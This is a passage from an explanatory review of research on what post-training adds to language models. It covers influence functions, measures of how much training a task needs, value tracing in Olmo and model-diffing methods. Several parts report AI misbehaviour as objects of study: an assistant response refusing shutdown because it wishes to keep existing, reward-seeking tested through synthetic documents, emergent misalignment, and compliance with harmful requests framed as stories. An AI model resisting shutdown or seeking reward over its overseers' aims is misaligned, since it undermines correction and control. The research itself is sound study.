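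| Model | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
| with new output layer | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 80 | 23 |
| with new output layer | 22.6 | 0 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4 | 0 | 71 |

The new output layer removed all the harmful answers on this test and achieved 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. By contrast, fine-tuning the smaller model on LIMA's examples raised its share of harmful answers from 66% to 84%.

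In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the total price of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices. With the new output layer, the model multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct answer, 694. The researchers take the wrong sum as a sign that arithmetic needs changes in the deeper layers, but one error is weak evidence for that. The new output layer also changed how the model solved the problem, which is more than a change of style. This was possible because the model's output becomes part of its input, so once it had written "To find the total cost", the unchanged layers continued differently.

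A change to only the last layer can also be very large. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters, or 2 billion bits at the usual precision. When the task complexity researchers tried this method on Olmo3-7B and GSM8K, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that a single layer can read out.

The definition based on retraining the output layer depends on what the base model's existing internal computations can support, however long the change takes to describe. Task complexity instead measures how short that description can be, wherever in the model the change is made. The 13-parameter change of Morris and colleagues is therefore superficial by task complexity but might not be by the output-layer definition.

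### Whether a few bits mean that the model already knew

A short program that works proves that the base model needed very little outside information to reach a given score, but not that the model already had the skill in a usable form. For example, the sentence "f writes a string backwards" takes only 216 bits uncompressed, but it defines an invented function, and the model can't have learned that definition in pretraining.

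Encryption is a more extreme example. A 128-bit key lets a computer read an entire archive of encrypted files, none of which it could read without the key, so needing only a few bits doesn't show that an ability was already there. This matters for safety because Donoway and colleagues suggest that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill with little data and computing power. That follows if the few bits are easy to find, as when one ordinary example supplies them. If finding them takes a long training run, only people who can afford the run have access at first, although they could then share the result in one short message.

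Program length also doesn't measure running time. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take impractically long to finish. Similarly, a script of a few thousand bits could make a base model spend a month writing arithmetic problems, checking its answers with Python and training on the correct ones. A measure based only on length would count whatever the model learned that month as almost no added information, even if the model could do none of it at the start. A limit on computing time would avoid this, just as a limit on the number of samples makes pass@k meaningful.

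A large number of bits doesn't prove that a skill was absent either, because the result depends on how the researchers trained the model. Donoway and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate can raise the EDL even when the model, the data and the final performance stay the same. The two runs with EDLs of 0.9 and 3.4 bits could be the same model trained with different settings. The choice of training method has an even larger effect. Morris and colleagues found that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. Many of the bits in SFT probably encode the wording of the example answers, whereas reinforcement learning works with text that the model already writes. A researcher who measured only the SFT run might conclude that the model had to learn the skill from scratch. Donoway and colleagues define the EDL for SFT and say that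 reinforcement learning will need further work, so the measure can't yet settle whether training taught new skills to the reasoning models that prompted much of the debate.

Comparisons are more reliable than single totals, as long as only the starting model changes and the training method, data and test stay the same. The multiplication experiment was a comparison like this. Olmo3's developers publish its training data and code, so outsiders could run a similar comparison on a realistic scale. They could repeat the post-training without any GSM8K problems, then measure how many bits each version of the model needs to reach the same score.

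## Tracing outputs to training examples

Researchers can look for the training text that made a particular output likely, instead of comparing the trained model with its base model. Suppose a model can factor polynomials. If all the examples that taught it to do so are in the post-training data, post-training probably created the skill. If they are web pages about algebra from the pretraining data, the skill may be older. An influence function estimates how removing one example from the training data would change the model's outputs. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing the example, training a new model from scratch and comparing the outputs, but a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of passages, and each removal would take a complete training run.

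### How one example moves the parameters

Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss on the training data. Each example has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that describes how the example's loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If one example then counts for slightly less, the sum is no longer zero, and the parameters shift until it is zero again. The size of the shift depends on how sharply the loss curves. The shift changes the query, which is the output that the researcher wants to explain.

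For a training example z and a query z′, the influence score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where L is the loss and the trained model supplies all the values.

- ∇L(z) is the training example's gradient, which describes how the example pulls on the parameters.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the pull count for more where the loss is flat, because the other examples offer little resistance there, and for less where the loss is steep.
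- ∇L(z′) is the query gradient, which describes how the query's loss responds to each parameter.

A positive score means that the example supports the output. With n training examples, removing z should raise the query's loss by about the score divided by n. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

### A case small enough to check

Suppose the whole model is one number θ, and training fits it to the values 0, 0 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each value z. The best fit is the mean, 2. At θ = 2, the three gradients are 2, 2 and −4, which add up to zero. The curvature of the loss is 1 everywhere.

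Removing the 6 lowers its weight from 1/3 to 0, so the estimated shift is −4/3 and the estimated new value is 0.67. Retraining on the remaining two values gives 0. The estimated shift is in the right direction but only two thirds as large as the true one, because the estimate uses the curvature of the loss over all three examples, while retraining uses only two. In this model, the shortfall is 1/n of the true shift for n training examples, so it would hardly matter with a million examples.

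Now take a query whose correct value is 5. The model's loss on it is 4.5 and the query gradient is −3.

| Removed example | Influence score | Estimated change in query loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | +4 | +8 |
| one of the zeros | −6 | −2 | −2.5 |

Both estimates are too small, but they correctly show that the 6 helps and the zeros hurt. Most studies of language models use the scores only to rank examples, so errors in size matter less than errors in order.

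### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. That is too many to store, let alone invert, so researchers replace the Hessian with something simpler.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, without using the Hessian. It simplifies an older method, TracIn, which adds up such comparisons over checkpoints saved during training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) explains that an example is influential under TracIn if the update it causes clearly reduces the loss on a set of validation examples.

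TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), replaces the Hessian with a table of how the gradients' components vary together. This gives less weight to directions that would otherwise dominate every comparison. The paper's largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the method could score all 365 million passages in its training corpus without first selecting those that shared words with the query.

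K-FAC estimates the curvature but ignores links between layers. It describes each layer with two tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two K-FAC tables have a million entries each. A refined version, EK-FAC, makes another pass through the data to correct this estimate.

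Researchers using any of these methods still have to compute a gradient for every training example they want to score, so many search only a sample of the corpus.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to large language models. They used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with the method was a vision model with 300 million. In most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages.

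No single training passage had much effect on the largest model's responses. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1 for the eight queries the researchers plotted. The responses they examined probably drew on many passages rather than a few memorised ones.

The kind of training passage that most influenced a response changed with the size of the model. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the response, such as an article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a piece of science fiction in which a ship's computer pleads with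 the crew to stay. Word order was also surprisingly important. If a query asks for the first US president, a passage that names Washington before the office would have almost no influence on the answer, even though it states the same fact.

A fine-tuned assistant wrote many of these responses, but Grosse and colleagues computed the scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained. They therefore interpret the scores as explaining how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it.

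Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. They gave two models from Cohere's Command R series 40 questions of each kind. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for the correct answer.

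| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The sample contained answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents tended to demonstrate the method. On the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included the right formula or a program for it for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too. This overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and each factual question relied on mostly different documents.

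Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than looking up stored answers. The evidence favours that view for these simple tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed rare documents with the exact solutions, but consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers.

Repetition is another possible explanation. If thousands of pages contain "7 − 4 = 3", removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even if the model has memorized the answer. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of the factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, also have answers that many pages repeat.

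### Removing target sentences and retraining

Neither study pretrained a new model without the influential documents to see whether the behaviour would disappear. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, worked in the reverse order with small models. They removed sentences that should matter from the training data, retrained to confirm that they did, and then tested whether influence functions could find them. They did this for four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

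1. Find all the training sentences that contain the target, and remove them from a copy of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered copy.
3. Keep the test items that only the first model gets right, since the model must have needed the removed sentences for those.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on these items, and count how many of the top ten contain the target.

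The models were GPT-2-type models, and the largest learned from 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For the facts, the researchers also trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each grammar item has a correct and an incorrect sentence. A model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability, which happens half the time by chance. For each fact, the model has to rank the right answer above 4 to 59 alternatives in three different wordings. The researchers counted only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten training sentences.

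The table gives the accuracy of the largest models, in per cent.

| Target | Correct and incorrect example | Full corpus | Without target sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 |
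| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Facts, open corpus | | 18.8 | 15.1 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | 20.5 | 17.3 |

Accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the grammatical phenomena. It stayed high for quantifiers after "there", possibly because the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version of an item minus its influence on the incorrect version, which largely cancels the effect of a shared topic. The next table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the target.

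| Target | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, the best method, TrackStar, reached 35% on the open corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Randomly chosen sentences would do much worse, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of each corpus. So influence functions find relevant text, but even with the best method, about half or more of the top ten lacked the target in every case except quantifiers.

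Some of these misses may be errors in the labels. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the filter for wh-islands found only 62% of the real cases, and 62% of what it found was correct. The result for negative polarity items comes from just 33 test items.

Many of the other misses contained part of the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" links "boy" with a masculine pronoun and could help a model prefer "himself" to "herself". Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC found for facts from Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Many misses, including some of these partial matches, were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

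### A comparison with keyword search

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It scored perfectly on reflexives, where K-FAC scored 30%. It did about as well as K-FAC on wh-islands and worse than the best influence method on everything else.

The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had identified the target sentences by their reflexive pronouns, and the two versions of a test sentence differ only in that pronoun. A search for the word would therefore find the targets. The subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ranked any sentence about France highly, whether or not it mentioned Paris. It did much better when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

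Results from other comparisons are also mixed. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites benchmarks on which gradient methods do better.

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same sentences for a model with random parameters. Finding text on the right topic is therefore poor evidence that a model learned something from that text. In this experiment, the evidence comes from the second training run.

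### Facts that survived the removal

Removing the supporting sentences lowered factual accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, but this was the net result of larger gains and losses. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. The model trained on the filtered corpus missed 261 of these but got 158 others right that the full model had missed. Some of the gains came from having fewer sentences about wrong answers in the corpus. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model was less likely to name Warsaw as the Czech capital, so Prague could become its top answer. Chance probably contributed to both gains and losses, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind and the two models were trained on their sentences in different orders.

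The model trained on the filtered text still knew the other 398 facts, or 60% of those the full model knew, even though the filter had removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both names, and sentences with only one of them unless that name was very common. The model may have learned some of these facts from sentences that spelled the names in ways the filter missed. It may also have inferred them from related facts, or picked an answer that is often right. A model that has never read about a certain Jan Kowalski can still guess from the name that he was born in Poland.

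Sentences that state a fact can be enough to teach it without being necessary. Suppose two sets of documents could each teach a model the same fact. Removing only one set changes nothing, so a removal test shows no effect for either, but removing both keeps the model from learning the fact. It would be wrong to call one of the sets the source, or to conclude that neither was. A removal test measures only how much performance drops when a given set is missing and everything else stays in place.

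A model's knowledge of grammar can also have several sources. Sindlinger and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. They also describe a study of 15 grammatical phenomena by Dai and colleagues (2026), in which removing influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon being tested lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. This indirect evidence therefore affects what a model learns.

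The same problem arises when researchers try to credit a skill to post-training. If they remove every post-training example of long division and the finished model can still do it, the base model may already have had the skill, or the model may have learned it from other post-training problems.

### Objections to the leave-one-out estimate

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a large network can be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no downward curvature and add a small constant, called damping. This changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that it now approximates how the finished model would respond to a small change in how much a training example counts, if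 the model's parameters and outputs had to stay close to their current values. They checked their estimates against that quantity rather than against retrained models, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations, such as the formation of a new circuit (a group of parameters that together carry out some computation). This is a serious limitation here, because learning a new skill may well involve such a reorganisation.

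Even exact retraining may give no clear answer, because two training runs on the same data differ if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. Suppose the log-probability of a response varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing a document lowers it by 0.1, which would be a large effect for the 52-billion-parameter model. To detect that effect with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* warns that a method that agrees with such noisy retraining results may still fail to find the right documents.

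Leave-one-out scores can also miss group effects. If a corpus contains two identical copies of a document, removing one may have no effect, even though removing both would. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundant text and distractors make attribution less accurate. Gradient methods usually average over all of a document's tokens, so one relevant sentence on a long page has little effect on the score. The paper's remedy is to score the tokens separately and combine only the highest scores.

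The usual score depends on the loss over the whole answer, so if a model answers a question about soup in a flattering tone, the score may well pick out recipes. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces that loss with a measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model's activations at one layer point in a direction linked to flattery. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds examples of the intended trait more directly, whereas the usual score tends to pick up generic concepts in the query.

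*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one copy of the model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for training examples whose loss differs between the two copies. Its attribution scores agreed well with the results of retraining from scratch.

Post-training data sets are much smaller, so researchers can more easily test influence scores by retraining. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did this with a one-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,500 pairs of summaries to predict which summary people prefer. Removing the 10% of examples that looked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the 30% that looked most helpful had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing,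 when GradSim chose the examples and to about 56% when influence functions did. GradSim, which takes less compute, was therefore better at finding the most helpful examples, although it ranked below influence functions in the grammar experiments.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores often correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers delete examples or change their weight. It compares both methods with rewriting the answers in influential SFT examples. If many examples teach the same thing, deleting a few may have no effect, but rewriting those few to teach something else might have one.

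### Following influence through both stages

To find out which stage taught a model something, researchers need the data from both stages and a way to follow a pretraining example's effect through post-training. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) introduced such a method and found that its scores correlated strongly with the true change in loss after researchers removed the examples from the pretraining data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended it to language models with billions of parameters. For a pretraining example z and an output x of the fine-tuned model, their score is

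$$\mathcal{I}(z,x)=\nabla m(x)^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{pt}}(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient and the pretraining Hessian estimate how the base model's parameters would shift. The fine-tuning Hessian determines how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and the query gradient converts the remaining shift into a change in the output. α describes how strongly the fine-tuned parameters are tied to the base model's.

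With one parameter and a fine-tuning curvature of h, the share of the shift that survives is α/(h + α). If α is 1 and the fine-tuning data don't constrain the parameter at all, h is 0 and the whole shift survives. If they constrain it strongly, with h equal to 9, only a tenth does. Pretraining therefore has little influence on anything that the fine-tuning data determine firmly. (The published formula omits the factor α in the numerator, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

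Bao and colleagues report that this score traced facts better than the single-stage score. The new score assumes that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to those of the base model, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce this. The 13-parameter experiment also showed that a model's behavior can change substantially even when its parameters stay close to the base model's. To save computing time, Bao and colleagues scored only pretraining documents similar in meaning to the query, so they could have missed the more distant connections that Grosse and colleagues found in large models.

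Tracing outputs to training data also risks circular reasoning. Bao and colleagues trace outputs to pretraining data because earlier work suggests that models acquire most of their knowledge there. Ruis and colleagues took their answers from fine-tuned models but scored only pretraining documents, because earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities. Both limits are reasonable, but a search that leaves out the post-training data will trace every output to pretraining, so its results can't be further evidence that a skill came from there.

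In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) compare training stages, but only within pretraining. They measure how much an example's update reduces the squared distance between the model's current and final parameters. An update that reduces the distance from 10 to 9 contributes 100 − 81 = 19. Across 18 versions of the Pythia models, literary texts contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later. The estimates for individual examples were less reliable early on. In a check on the smallest model, their correlation with the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

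Researchers could in principle extend this measure to post-training, but it would show how far each stage moved the parameters, not which skills it added. None of these studies scores pretraining and post-training examples on the same scale for a given output, which a direct comparison of the two stages would require.

Reinforcement learning needs a different approach, because the model generates its own training examples. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies attribution to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scores the model's answers by how much they influenced training. These scores could help show whether a skill is new. If the most influential answers came from the first few training steps, when the model had barely changed, the starting model could probably have written them too. Later answers may have depended on what the model had learned by then. Repeated sampling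 from the starting model could check either conclusion.

### Relevant documents and usable abilities

Even if a researcher has the data from both stages and finds that the most influential examples for a solved algebra problem are all pretraining pages about algebra, the base model may still have been unable to solve it. Influence scores measure changes in log-probability, so a page that raises the probability of a correct solution from 0.3 to 0.8 gets about the same score, roughly 1, as a page that raises it from 1 in 10⁶⁰ to 2.7 in 10⁶⁰. In the second case, the base model would not produce the solution in any realistic number of samples.

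The documents may also have taught only parts of the skill. In the experiments with invented functions, for example, a model could apply two functions separately but not one after the other. Pages about each function would be relevant to the combined task, so they might well get high scores.

Retraining with and without the relevant data at each stage would give a clearer answer. In a made-up example, a researcher trains four models and measures the percentage of algebra problems each solves.

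| | Post-training without algebra | Post-training with algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without algebra | 5 | 10 |
| Pretraining with algebra | 10 | 60 |

Removing algebra from pretraining lowers the score from 60 to 10, and removing it from post-training does the same. Each stage seems to account for 50 points, although the two together raised the score by only 55. We can't credit the skill to either stage alone, because each contributes little without the other. With algebra in pretraining but not in post-training, the model scores 10 (lower left), so pretraining on algebra did not give it a reliable ability to solve these problems. If that score had been 55, the same pretraining pages could still have ranked highest for influence on the finished model's solutions, but the model would have had most of the ability before any post-training on algebra.

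## Testing whether a trained value is more than a style

In research on language models, a value is a consideration, such as honesty or privacy, that affects how a model answers questions with no answer key, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is having an affair. Researchers can't count right answers to these questions before and after training, as they can with algebra problems. They usually have a second model judge which values an answer favours, and that model has its own biases.

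Repeated sampling is also much less useful for testing values. A base model can write as an honest person or a swindler, depending on the prompt, so it can express almost any value within a few samples. It is more useful to know which values a model acts on by default and how much it takes to change them. Refusals are weak evidence because a refusal may be only a phrase. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" were among the tokens that distinguished chat models from their base models. A model that has learned to write them whenever a request mentions explosives may still answer the same request when it is phrased in technical chemical terms.

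### What would count as acquiring a value

Suppose a company trains a model to keep patients' medical records private. If the model has acquired a value and not just a phrase, it should also hesitate to read out a lodger's letters, which no training example mentioned. It should make the same choice whether the request is formal, chatty or in French, and even when protecting privacy means giving up something else it was trained to provide, such as a complete answer. If privacy and helpfulness both favour the same answer, the test can't show which of them produced it.

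*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* tests consistency by ranking each model's values from some of its choices and using the ranking to predict others. The predictions were right 62.4% of the time for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models therefore choose quite consistently, though a single habit, such as complying with everything, would also make choices predictable.

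Models' values are less stable when the wording changes. In *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) gave models examples in which a value always came with the same writing style, such as kindness in formal language. They then separated the two, so models had to choose between the value and the style. On average, the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, although they picked the right option when told which value each option expressed. The models learned from examples in a prompt, so fine-tuning might give a different result. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues tried to shift models' value rankings with six kinds of prompt and found that the rankings are not stable.

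Researchers can test whether a model keeps to a value when that value conflicts with reward by changing what the model treats as rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, reports and textbook pages written as if some claim were true. In this case, the claim is about what the authorities reward. If the model's behaviour changes to match the claim, the model was probably seeking reward. The researchers removed any description of AI models acting on the claim, because the model could have imitated those descriptions without seeking reward.

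A trained model that passes such tests may still have gained nothing from training, so the base model has to take them too.

### The values of one open model, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow a model's values through training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, did this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and a longer account of the study appeared in 2026 as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*. They used 43,960 queries, each of which pits two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A judge model placed every answer on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour) for both values, and the value with the higher mark won. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula that also ranks chess players, turned these contests into one score s per value:

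$$\Pr[a \text{ beats } b]=\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}$$

If privacy has a score of 1 and entertainment a score of 0, privacy should win about 73% of their contests.

The base model ranked safety-related values low, as expected of a program that simply continues a harmful request. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples. They then fell during direct preference optimisation (DPO), while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the ranking least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

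Ai2 reports that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, which nobody at Ai2 intended. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found the same effect when it trained several models on Olmo's roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that many of the pairs responsible placed a dangerous request inside a story, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. When Goodfire corrected for these examples, the models kept the gains in general performance without becoming less safe.

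The same data taught models to add web links to answers on sensitive topics, but the models invented almost all of the links. A test that counted sources would have shown a rise in helpfulness, although the models had learned only what a helpful answer looks like.

### Separating values from refusals

On this test, a model can score high on many values just by refusing. For example, refusing to copy a book may be the answer that best expresses respect for intellectual property. The researchers therefore gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample answers that were refusals. Among twelve leading models, these scores correlated strongly with many of the value rankings, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model's profile across the 265 values may therefore largely reflect how often it refuses.

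A second test used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with sample answers that contained no refusals. Values associated with refusal on the first test still tended to rise and fall together on the second, though less strongly. This is mild evidence that training changed something broader than a stock refusal phrase, since the link remained when the answers contained no refusals. But a model could also have learned a cautious tone, with warnings and referrals to professionals, that a judge would count as evidence of several values at once.

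The researchers also tried to predict the changes before training. They used the sample answers to find a direction in activation space for each value. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one, and they measured how far the average difference pointed in each value's direction. For the DPO stage, the predicted order of the changes matched the actual order with a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match. But most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse, and Sun and colleagues think the method was probably detecting that one trait. A correlation across 265 values can be high even if only one underlying trait changed.

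*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls its results across more models and data sets "somewhat inconclusive". Activations worked better for DPO, while ordinary text embeddings, which don't use the model, worked better for SFT. Activations had an advantage with a set of buggy computer programs that reduced some safety-related values in Olmo. The embeddings captured only harmless requests for code and didn't predict the reduction.

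A further experiment used 16,000 of the preference pairs twice, once as published and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped pairs, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more. The answers differed by the same amount in both versions, so the effect must have depended on the starting model, which SFT had already made cautious. Training apparently works better when it matches a model's existing values than when it goes against them.

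*Value Drifts* (2025) examines similar stages in Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models. It acknowledges that pretraining might already introduce values but doesn't examine that stage, so it can show where values change within post-training but not where a value first came from.

### Amplifying what training changed

Every test so far requires researchers to know which values to ask about. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) offers a way to find changes that nobody thought of. At each step, a program takes the two models' logits (their token scores before the softmax) and exaggerates the difference:

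$$z_{\text{amp}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

The method samples a token from the resulting distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token's weight is p_new × (p_new / p_old)^α, where p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after training. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, its weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is a probability of about 9% after rescaling. A token whose probability did not change gets no boost. Small changes at many tokens also multiply over a whole answer.

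Goodfire tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, compared with once in 30 with α = 0.3.

In another case, an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters was asked to say something hurtful about a birthday party. Before RLVR, it refused in all of 50,000 tries, and afterwards it complied once in 100. With 95% confidence, its earlier compliance rate was below about one in 17,000, so RLVR made compliance at least 160 times as common. RLVR may have weakened the habit of refusing that the model learned in earlier post-training, rather than taught it to be hurtful.

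After only 5% of the RLVR run, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary tries, but the amplified version complied in one of every 25. That is four times the rate of the fully trained model. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, and presents it as a way to find behaviours that other tests must then confirm. Because α was 20 here, a large exaggeration, researchers should check whether the unamplified model ever does the same thing.

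### Reading the difference in activations

A second method compares the two models' internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other for the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They used Patchscope to convert this average into related words, or added a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote.

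The traces were surprisingly easy to read. One model had acquired a liking for cats by training only on lists of numbers, and the difference in activations yielded the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An agent based on GPT-5 then used the results for 33 fine-tuned models to work out what each had learned. It correctly identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39% after 50 exchanges.

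Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces partly because all the examples share a topic. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by assigning more probability to baking-related text in every context. Removing this constant bias made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but made two of three models better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the aim of the fine-tuning, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training like that used to produce chat assistants left few or no traces.

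A readable trace is better evidence of what the training data were about than of what the model values. The word "stocks" may appear in the trace of a model trained on either reckless or prudent financial advice. From the traces alone, the agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of six models with emergent misalignment. Training a model on honesty in many settings, as developers should, will probably leave no trace that this method can detect.

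### A character the base model could already write

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) interpret these changes as the choice of a character. To predict novels, speeches and forum threads, a base model has to learn how many kinds of people think and talk. Post-training then elicits and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. They do not claim that the character stays exactly as the base model would have written it.

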